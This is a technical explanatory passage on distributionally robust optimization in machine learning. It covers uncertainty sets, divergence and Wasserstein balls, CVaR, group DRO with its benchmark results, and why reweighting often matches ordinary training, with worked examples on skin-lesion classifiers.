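# Distributionally robust learning: uncertainty sets around training distributions and the separation of classes

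## Worst-case learning and the set of distributions it guards against

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training a model whose deployment data may differ from its training data. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average loss on the training data. A distributionally robust method starts from a set of probability distributions around those data and minimizes the highest average loss under any distribution in the set. This set is called the *uncertainty set*, and is also often called an ambiguity set. Its design matters because the trained model's guarantee covers only the distributions in the set.

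### Ordinary training and distribution shift

Consider a classifier that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and benign, a task that appears in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), by Castro, Walker and Glocker. Each training example pairs an image $x$ with a label $y$ from a biopsy. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ scores the model with parameters $\theta$ on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss an error rate. Training on $n$ examples then means solving

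$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). The average is an expectation under the empirical distribution, which places probability $1/n$ on each training example. It estimates the expectation under the unknown distribution that produced the examples. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) points out that ERM assumes the test distribution equals the training distribution.

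Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish several ways that substitution can fail. The sample may be so small that the model fits its noise. The deployment distribution may differ from the one that produced the sample. Or outliers and measurement errors may have corrupted the sample before training began. Distributionally robust methods address the first two problems, and classical robust statistics addresses the third.

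A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and deployment distributions. Researchers usually classify shifts by factoring the joint distribution of images and labels, as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and asking which factor changes.

| Form of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change (covariate shift) | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A clinic sees older patients, so kinds of image that were rare in training become common |
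| Class proportions change (label or prevalence shift) | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | A screening clinic finds melanoma in 5% of lesions, where the training data had 20% |
| Inputs within a class change (conditional or manifestation shift) | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | Melanomas look different in another population |
| The labelling rule changes (concept or annotation shift) | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | Another hospital uses a different threshold for "malignant" |

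The boundaries between types of shift are less firm than the table suggests. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also classes differences between scanners as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put scanner differences in a separate category, acquisition shift, because a new scanner changes how anatomy is turned into an image but not the anatomy itself.

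A change in one factor usually changes the factors of the other split too. Suppose a certain pigment pattern appears in 60% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions. If 20% of lesions are melanomas, a lesion with the pattern is a melanoma with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. In the screening clinic, where 5% are melanomas, the probability is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. The pattern is equally common within each class in both settings, but a lesion that has it is more likely to be melanoma in the first and benign in the second.

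A practitioner who knows which factor has changed can often correct for it. For example, if they know the new class proportions, they can weight each training example by the ratio of its class's new share to its old share. But recalibrating for prevalence assumes that nothing else has shifted, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a remedy for scanner changes fails when prevalence changes. Scanner and prevalence changes can also affect a model's outputs in similar ways, so the outputs alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

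Some shifts have no general remedy. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a two-class task in which the probabilities of the two labels are swapped for every input, so whatever the model learned is now wrong. Castro and colleagues observe that learning from the training data is arguably pointless if the difference between training and deployment has no limit. An uncertainty set limits the differences that the model must guard against.

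### The worst-case objective

Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the uncertainty set. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

The inner supremum is the model's *worst-case risk*, the highest expected loss over the distributions $Q$ in the set. (It is a supremum rather than a maximum because there may be no single distribution that attains this value.) It is taken for a fixed $\theta$, so two models can have different worst distributions.

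Suppose lesion classifier A errs on 10% of benign lesions and 50% of melanomas, while classifier B errs on 20% of each. On training data with 20% melanomas, A's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% and B's is 20%, so ERM selects A. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution with between 0% and 50% melanomas in which the distribution of images within each class is unchanged. A's error rate is highest at 50% melanomas, where it reaches 30%. B's error rate is 20% on every distribution in the set, so DRO selects B.

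Whether A or B has the lower worst-case risk depends on how far the share may move. If it may rise by $r$, A's worst-case risk is $0.18 + 0.4r$, which exceeds B's once $r$ is above 5 percentage points. The slope, 0.4 for A and zero for B, is an example of what Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) call worst-case sensitivity in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. This is the rate at which the worst-case cost initially rises as the set grows from a single distribution. In their account, DRO trades average cost against this sensitivity, and the choice of set determines which sensitivity is involved.

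*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes other ways to aggregate over the set besides DRO's worst case. Distributionally favourable optimization minimizes the loss under the *best* distribution in the set, which suits data that look worse than they are because of corruption. A milder relative of DRO requires robustness to most perturbations but not the rarest.

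### Centre, discrepancy and radius

Most uncertainty sets in current use are balls,

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, Q : D(Q, \hat P) \le r \,\},$$

and three choices fix such a ball. The *centre* $\hat P$ is usually the empirical distribution of the training data. The *discrepancy* $D$ measures how far another distribution lies from the centre, and the *radius* $r$ is the largest discrepancy that the set admits. Earlier sets constrained moments instead, such as the mean and the variance. The survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains the change: strikingly different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always contains implausible members, whereas a ball can shrink until only its centre remains.

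The discrepancies are easiest to compare on a distribution with two points. Suppose each lesion is described only by its diameter, and the centre puts probability 0.8 on 3 mm and 0.2 on 7 mm. One alternative gives each of these diameters probability 0.5. In another, a new camera adds 0.1 mm to every measurement, which moves the points to 3.1 mm and 7.1 mm without changing their probabilities.

An *f-divergence* works on the ratio of the two probabilities at each point $z$:

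$$D_f(Q, \hat P) = \sum_{z} \hat P(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The chi-squared divergence has $f(s) = (s-1)^2$. For the even split the ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.5625. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has $f(s) = s \log s - s + 1$, and its sum simplifies to $\sum Q \log (Q/\hat P)$, here about 0.223. Exchanging the two distributions changes that figure to 0.193, so the order of the arguments matters. For the new camera both divergences are infinite, because the centre gives the points 3.1 and 7.1 no probability at all.

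The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. For the even split, the difference is largest for the event "7 mm", so the distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For the camera, it is largest for "3.1 or 7.1 mm", which has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so the distance is 1. Total variation is an f-divergence with $f(s) = \tfrac12 |s-1|$.

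The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average cost of moving probability so as to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan for carrying grains from one shape to the other. With cost equal to distance,

$$W_1(Q, \hat P) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\left[d(z, \hat z)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all such plans, that is, over joint distributions of $z$ and $\hat z$ whose marginals are $Q$ and $\hat P$. The even split requires moving 0.3 of the probability by 4 mm, at a cost of 1.2 mm. The camera moves all of it by 0.1 mm.

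| Discrepancy from the centre | Even split | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.223 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.5625 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 1.2 mm | 0.1 mm |

Chi-squared divergence and Wasserstein distance rank the two shifts in opposite order. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.6 contains the even split but not the camera, however slight the camera's effect, while a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 mm contains the camera but not the even split. The usual rule of thumb is therefore to use f-divergences to guard against reweighting of the data and Wasserstein distances to guard against small changes to the data points.

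For labelled examples, a Wasserstein distance must also account for differences between labels. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) defines the distance between two examples as the distance between their inputs, plus a constant $\kappa$ if their labels differ. If $\kappa$ is infinite, every label stays fixed and only the inputs can change.

### The guarantee and its condition

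Let $Q^\star$ be the deployment distribution. For every model $\theta$,

$$Q^\star \in \mathcal{U} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{Q^\star}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;\le\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, write the guarantee of robust optimization as an implication of this kind. It follows directly from the definition of a supremum, and the DRO solution is the model that minimizes the right-hand side. The bound applies to the average over the deployment distribution, so it does not limit the error rate in one age group unless the set also contains a distribution concentrated on that group. It also does not give the probability that $Q^\star$ lies in the set. Sampling theory can supply that probability when the training examples come from $Q^\star$, but the training data alone are not enough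 to determine it when the distribution shifts at deployment.

The guarantee can be true but useless if the set does not include the shift that occurs. DRO selected classifier B with a bound of 20%, over a set in which only the class proportions vary. Suppose the clinic buys a camera that makes melanomas look paler, and B now misclassifies half of them. If the share of melanomas is still 20%, B's error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. A larger radius would not have helped. Even if the share could range from 0% to 100%, B's bound would still be 20%, because no distribution in the set has paler melanomas.

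A set can also be so large that no model does well on it. This happens if we replace the set of class proportions with all joint distributions of images and labels within total variation 0.3 of the training data. The worst of these moves 30% of the probability from examples the classifier gets right to examples it gets wrong. Every error rate rises by 30 points, to 48% for A and 50% for B, while tossing a coin guarantees an error of 50%. The order of A and B also reverses, so B was the robust choice only for the narrower set. Gotoh and colleagues refer to this danger when they warn that DRO solutions can be more fragile than the ordinary one.

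In some problems, even a small Wasserstein ball is too large a set to guard against. Kurtz and van Parys consider placing a service hub to minimize the average squared distance to customers, with a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the predicted distribution of customers. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the customers a distance $D$ uses $\varepsilon D$ of the ball's radius but adds roughly $\varepsilon D^2$ to the loss, so in the worst distribution very few customers are moved very far. If the region has radius $R$, the best achievable worst-case loss is at least $\min(r/2, R) \times R$. For $r = 0.1$ km, this lower bound is 2.5 km² in a region of radius 50 km and 25 km² in one of radius 500 km. In an unbounded region, the worst-case loss has no finite bound.

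They expect this problem to be common in modern machine learning, where predictions are often accurate but the provable limits on their errors are enormous. A radius that matches those limits makes the set too large to be useful in practice. In classification, this happens once the set includes a distribution in which images of melanomas and benign lesions are distributed identically, because no rule can then tell them apart.

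### Origins

The worst-case criterion is older than any of these sets. Abraham Wald advocated it in 1945. Leonard Savage thought it too conservative and in 1951 proposed minimizing regret instead. Operations researchers commonly credit the first distributionally robust problem to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

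The phrase "distributional robustness" comes from statistics, where Peter Huber proposed in 1964 that observed data are drawn from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. Blanchet and colleagues stress that Huber's statistician acts after the contamination and can hope to undo it, which favours optimistic estimators, whereas a decision-maker using DRO must choose before the shift and so prepares for the worst.

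Meanwhile, control engineers were designing systems that keep working when their parameters vary, and in 1973 Soyster proposed optimizing against the worst parameter value in a set. Researchers revived this idea in the late 1990s, but its solutions were often too cautious because it treated every value in the set equally. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this concern led researchers to use probability distributions again. From 2013 onwards, researchers replaced moment sets with balls around the empirical distribution, first for discrete data and then for continuous data, using optimal transport.

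Machine learning researchers had already been using some worst-case methods without recognizing them. Training with several standard regularizers, the penalties that discourage overfitting, is equivalent to minimizing a worst-case loss. Adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately perturbed inputs, is a special case of Wasserstein DRO in which the uncertainty set allows only bounded perturbations of each input.

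## Sets that reweight the training examples

The chi-squared ball in the lesion example excluded the new camera because the distribution at the ball's centre gave the camera's diameters zero probability. For the same reason, a chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P$ of any training set contains only distributions over the $n$ observed examples, which differ from $\hat P$ only in the weight they give each example.

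Kuhn and colleagues trace the restriction to the growth of $f$. Both $(s-1)^2$ and $s \log s$ grow faster than $s$, which makes any probability outside the training data infinitely costly. The function for total variation, $\tfrac12|s-1|$, grows only linearly, so moving 5% of the probability to unseen images costs just 0.05. Most work on total variation sets adds the requirement that $Q$ stay on the observed examples, which turns them into reweighting sets as well. (Exchanging the arguments of the Kullback-Leibler divergence also lets new points in, but then every distribution in the ball must keep some probability on every observed example.)

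### The worst-case weights

Let $w_i = Q(z_i)/\hat P(z_i)$ be the new weight of example $i$ relative to its old one, and let $\ell_i$ be its loss under a fixed model. The worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball of radius $r$ is

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1, \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(w_i) \le r.$$

For chi-squared, where $f(s) = (s-1)^2$, a short calculation solves it. Write $\bar\ell$ for the mean of the losses and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. Because the weights average 1,

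$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i \ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac1n\sum_i (w_i - 1)(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{r}\,\sigma,$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $w_i = 1 + \sqrt r\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\sigma$, so an example whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gains $\sqrt r$ in weight. With a small chi-squared ball, then, DRO minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on its variability.

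The formula fails when $r$ is large enough to make some weights negative. The dual problem covers that case too. Attach a price $\lambda \ge 0$ to the divergence and a price $\eta$ to the total weight. The problem then splits into one small maximization per example, of $w_i(\ell_i - \eta) - \lambda f(w_i)$, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\, \eta} \; \frac1n\sum_i \lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}\right) + \lambda r + \eta, \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_t\,\{st - f(t)\}.$$

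Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, minimize over $\lambda$ explicitly. In the chi-squared case this leaves

$$\inf_{\eta} \; \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} \right\},$$

where $(a)_+$ means $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. The dual also simplifies training: the learner can minimize over the model and $\eta$ together instead of solving a minimum over a maximum, and for a convex loss the joint problem is convex.

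For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\gamma)$, where the temperature $\gamma$ is set so that their divergence from uniform weights equals the radius. These weights put far more emphasis on extreme losses than chi-squared weights do. If the set is centered on the true distribution instead of the training sample, the worst-case risk is finite only if the loss has exponential moments.

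When $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball, which puts more weight on rare, high-loss examples and requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that the excess worst-case risk of the fitted model shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for $k \ge 2$ but only like $n^{-1/3}$ for $k = 1.5$, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator achieves a better rate.

### Every subpopulation above a given share

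*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure that originated in finance, replaces the limit on divergence with a cap on each weight, $w_i \le 1/\alpha$. The worst choice gives the full weight $1/\alpha$ to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and its dual is

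$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac1n\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\}.$$

A distribution $Q$ satisfies the cap exactly when the training distribution is a mixture of $Q$ and another distribution, with weight at least $\alpha$ on $Q$. The set therefore contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and nobody has to specify these subpopulations in advance.

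Suppose a classifier, C, errs on 2% of a majority that makes up 90% of people and on 40% of the remaining 10%. Its average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, and its error in the worst group is 40%. CVaR at the 10% level is higher than both, at 58%, because a subpopulation with a 10% share can include all the misclassified people, who are 5.8% of the population, and another 4.2% whom C classifies correctly. The 5.8% is made up of 4% from the minority and 1.8% from the majority. This subpopulation corresponds to no recognizable group of people, since its main distinguishing feature is that C misclassifies most of its members.

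### Why the 0-1 loss leads back to ordinary training

DRO, like ERM, selects C over a classifier D that errs on 7% of both groups, although anyone worried about the minority would choose D. D's CVaR at the 10% level is 70%, higher than C's. Under 0-1 loss, a classifier with average error $e$ has a CVaR at level $\alpha$ of $e/\alpha$, until it reaches 1. This rises with $e$ and doesn't depend on how the errors are split between groups.

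Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same thing happens with every f-divergence ball. Under 0-1 loss, examples have only two possible losses. Because $f$ is convex, the cheapest way to raise the error rate from $e$ to $q$ is to give all misclassified examples the same weight, $q/e$, and all the others the weight $(1-q)/(1-e)$. The divergence is then

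$$e\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right) + (1-e)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right),$$

which depends on the classifier only through $e$. For a given $q$, a classifier that starts with a higher error rate needs less divergence to get there, so a given radius takes it further. Worst-case risk and average error therefore rank classifiers identically as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. Once a classifier's worst-case risk reaches 1, every classifier with the same or a higher average error ties with it.

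In practice, training replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother surrogate, such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss, and the results for surrogates are weaker. If the model can represent any function and the learner knows the true distribution, then for the usual surrogates and a differentiable $f$, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model, the theorem shows that if the loss is differentiable and the model has a single real-valued output, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one whose slope increases more sharply on badly fitted examples. A steeper loss can still produce a different classifier, often one more sensitive to outliers, but it does not specifically target disadvantaged groups.

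The collapse does not extend to losses that measure more than whether a prediction is right or wrong. Duchi and Namkoong consider a learner who must choose one estimate for several populations with different means, under squared loss. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall average to the point that minimizes the worst population's loss, even though the learner never sees which population an observation came from. In a classification simulation, they trained linear models on 100 examples and then rotated the true boundary. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest under large rotations. This does not contradict the theorem about error rates, because they measured the hinge loss, which is a surrogate for the error rate.

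### Adding structure to the set

The argument for the collapse relies on the freedom to weight each example separately. Hu and his co-authors remove that freedom by dividing the data into categories and requiring all examples in a category to share one weight. Only the proportions of the categories can then change. For a chi-squared ball of moderate radius $r$, the worst-case risk is

$$R + \sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2},$$

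where $R$ is the average error, $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$, and $R_z$ is the error within it. The penalty now measures differences between categories. For C, at $r = 0.25$, the worst distribution raises the minority's share from 10% to 25% and the error to 11.5%. D has the same error in both groups, so its worst-case risk stays at 7%.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.8% | 7% |
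| Worst case, chi-squared radius 0.25, separate weights | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| CVaR at the 10% level | 58% | 70% |
| Worst case, chi-squared radius 0.25, one weight per group | 11.5% | 7% |
| Error in the worst group | 40% | 7% |

The comparison used linear models on eight classification datasets. DRO with a separate weight for each example had a higher ordinary test error than ERM on all eight. Under the worst change in class proportions, it did better than ERM on two datasets and worse on five, while DRO with one weight per class did better than ERM on seven. On a letter-recognition task, DRO with one weight per class reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The test used the same kind and size of shift as the training, so it shows that the method achieves its own objective, which DRO with separate weights often did not.

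A softer constraint defines subpopulations by their inputs alone, so that membership cannot depend on whether the label is wrong. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, develop a convex procedure that does this for all subpopulations of a given size. If group membership were the only input in the example above, the worst 10% would be the minority, with an error of 40% instead of 58%.

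### Group DRO

*Group DRO* uses known groups and lets their proportions change without limit. Earlier researchers had applied it to changes in class proportions and data sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks to counter *spurious correlations*, which are patterns that hold for most training examples but not in general. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can score well by recognizing the background.

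The method first assigns every training example to a group, here one of the four combinations of bird and background. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of group $g$. The uncertainty set consists of all mixtures $\sum_g q_g P_g$ in which the shares $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Expected loss is linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum when one group has a share of 1. The worst-case risk is therefore the highest average loss in any group. The method needs the group labels for training but not for prediction.

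Training alternates between the shares and the model:

1. Start with equal shares.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's share by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the shares to sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new share.

Suppose two groups have constant losses of 0.02 and 0.40 and the step size is 1. After one update of each group, the second group's share of the weight is 59%, and after ten it is 98%. In practice, the second group's loss falls as training gives it more weight, and the shares shift again. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. For convex losses, their algorithm converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

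Fixed weights cannot always replace this procedure. If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the examples has the DRO solution among its minimizers, but there may be no such weighting if the loss is not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example problem in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Their experiments also used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training examples in Waterbirds and 1,387 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

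With standard training, group DRO barely improved test accuracy on the worst group except on Waterbirds. The networks were *overparameterized*, with enough capacity to fit virtually every training example. Fitting them brings the loss near zero in every group, which nearly minimizes both the average and the worst-case objectives. The rare groups' errors appeared only on test data.

This changed when the researchers regularized more strongly, either by increasing the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more or by stopping training early, so that no model could fit every training example. ERM then lost accuracy on the rare groups, while DRO preserved it. With the strong penalty, worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for DRO. This gap overstates DRO's advantage, because the penalty made ERM worse than it was under standard training. It would be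 fairer to tune the penalty and the length of training for each method, and to include the simple alternative of sampling every group equally often.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, tuned | Equal sampling, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
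| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from equal sampling on the two image datasets and from adaptive weighting on MultiNLI. Tuned group DRO had an average accuracy 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM. Its tuning also included an adjustment that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples, because small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, this adjustment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

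### Why weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why standard training fails. The analysis covers any method that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, including DRO methods whose weights change at every step.

In a linear model with prediction $\theta \cdot x$, squared loss, and more parameters than examples, the gradient of example $i$'s loss is a multiple of $x_i$. Changing the example's weight rescales this gradient without changing its direction. However the weights vary during gradient descent, the parameters equal their starting value plus some linear combination of $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore gives the same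 model as ERM.

With logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit. If each example's weight settles at a positive value, their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin on the training examples, which again does not depend on the weights. For wide neural networks under squared loss, the gap between the reweighted model's predictions and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width increases. A small penalty on the parameters does not help much either, because if the regularized network still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from ERM's by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

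Zhai and colleagues trained linear models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO. All three methods converged to the same model with no penalty or a weak one. When the penalty was 100 times stronger, the training loss stayed above zero and the methods produced different models.

The theorems assume linear models or very wide, fully connected networks, and training that continues without early stopping. They are consistent with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who obtained their large gains by giving up a perfect fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping has usually not been enough for a significant advantage over ERM in benchmarks drawn from real applications. They suggest changing what reweighting cannot affect, for example by pretraining on more data, or using losses that enforce larger margins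 for small groups.

### Shifts within groups and between labelling rules

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at deployment as it did in training. With 56 waterbirds over land, that is a strong assumption. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, therefore let the distributions within the groups vary too:

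$$\mathcal U = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Big\}.$$

The group shares $q_g$ are free, as before. $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any part of the probability may move, so the set reaches beyond the observed examples. The method measures movement in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels, keeps labels fixed, and sets $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ to allow more movement in smaller groups. Training follows group DRO's loop, except that before updating the shares and the model, the algorithm shifts each example's hidden representation by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that increases its loss. The procedure minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

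To test the hierarchical method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds over land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% after this change, while the hierarchical method's fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. On the altered Waterbirds the difference was smaller, 93.7% against 91.7%. Allowing movement within groups helped on CelebA, but an error rate of almost 28% in the worst group suggests that small movements of the hidden representation do not capture well how the glasses changed the images.

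Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study a setting with labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and unlabelled data from the place of deployment. Group DRO would mix the sources' joint distributions of inputs and labels. But the learner can already observe the deployment inputs, so *conditional group DRO* fixes their distribution $Q_X$ and mixes only the labelling rules:

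$$\mathcal U = \Big\{ (Q_X, T_{Y|X}) \;:\; T_{Y|X} = \sum_l \gamma_l P^{(l)}_{Y|X},\; \gamma_l \ge 0,\; \sum_l \gamma_l = 1 \Big\}.$$

Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, one hospital's data give a 30% probability of melanoma and another's give 60%. The set then allows any probability between the two. Under cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, the best worst-case prediction for this image alone is 50%, because the expected loss would be higher for a lower prediction if the true probability were 60%, or for a higher prediction if it were 30%. When the sources differ on which label is more likely, the robust model gives both labels equal probability.

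Conditional group DRO must estimate each source's labelling rule on inputs that may have been rare in that source. Guo and colleagues use an estimator that corrects for first-order errors in these estimates. In a simulation with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than both group DRO and ERM for every mix of the training data, although this worst-case risk was the one it minimizes. When all the sources and the target have the same input distribution, conditional group DRO is the same as group DRO.

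Guo and colleagues also show that standard confidence intervals can fail for such a model. If the sources' labelling rules are almost identical, small changes in the data can change the worst-case mixture substantially, and if one source dominates, the mixture is at the edge of the allowed range. In both cases, the estimated parameters may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. They construct intervals that remain valid in these cases by repeatedly perturbing the estimated problem at random. The worst-case bound still depends on the deployment labelling rule being a mixture of the sources' rules, with the same proportions for every input.

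## Sets that move the training examples

A Wasserstein ball allows the training examples themselves to change, not only their weights. It contains every distribution that a transport plan can produce from the training data at an average cost of at most $r$, where $c(z, z_i)$ is the cost of moving example $z_i$ to $z$. A plan may move an example whole, split its probability among several destinations, or leave it where it is.

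### The price of a move

A direct search over these distributions has infinitely many unknowns. Duality replaces it with a single number $\lambda$ and a separate search for each example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use it in this form:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\sup_{z}\,\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big]\right\}.$$

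Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. The inner supremum moves example $i$ to wherever its loss minus the penalty for the move is highest. If no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, the example stays where it is. The term $\lambda r$ is the penalty for using the full movement allowance $r$.

Half of the proof is short. For any plan with an average cost of at most $r$, the average loss after the move equals the average of $(\text{loss} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost})$ plus $\lambda$ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of the suprema and the second is at most $\lambda r$, so every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The harder half shows that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk.

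Suppose a classifier gets ten lesions right, and their diameters lie 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5 mm from its decision boundary. Labels are fixed, movement is measured as the change in diameter, and a lesion counts as an error once its diameter reaches the boundary. A radius of 0.3 mm allows an average movement of 0.3 mm per lesion, or 3 mm in total. This is just enough to move the nearest three to the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 30%. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ per mm, moving those three gives net gains of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.15 over all ten lesions. Adding $\lambda r = 0.15$ gives a bound of 30%, equal to the worst-case error rate. With a penalty of 1 per mm, the bound is 35%, which is valid but looser.

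### Linear classifiers and norm penalties

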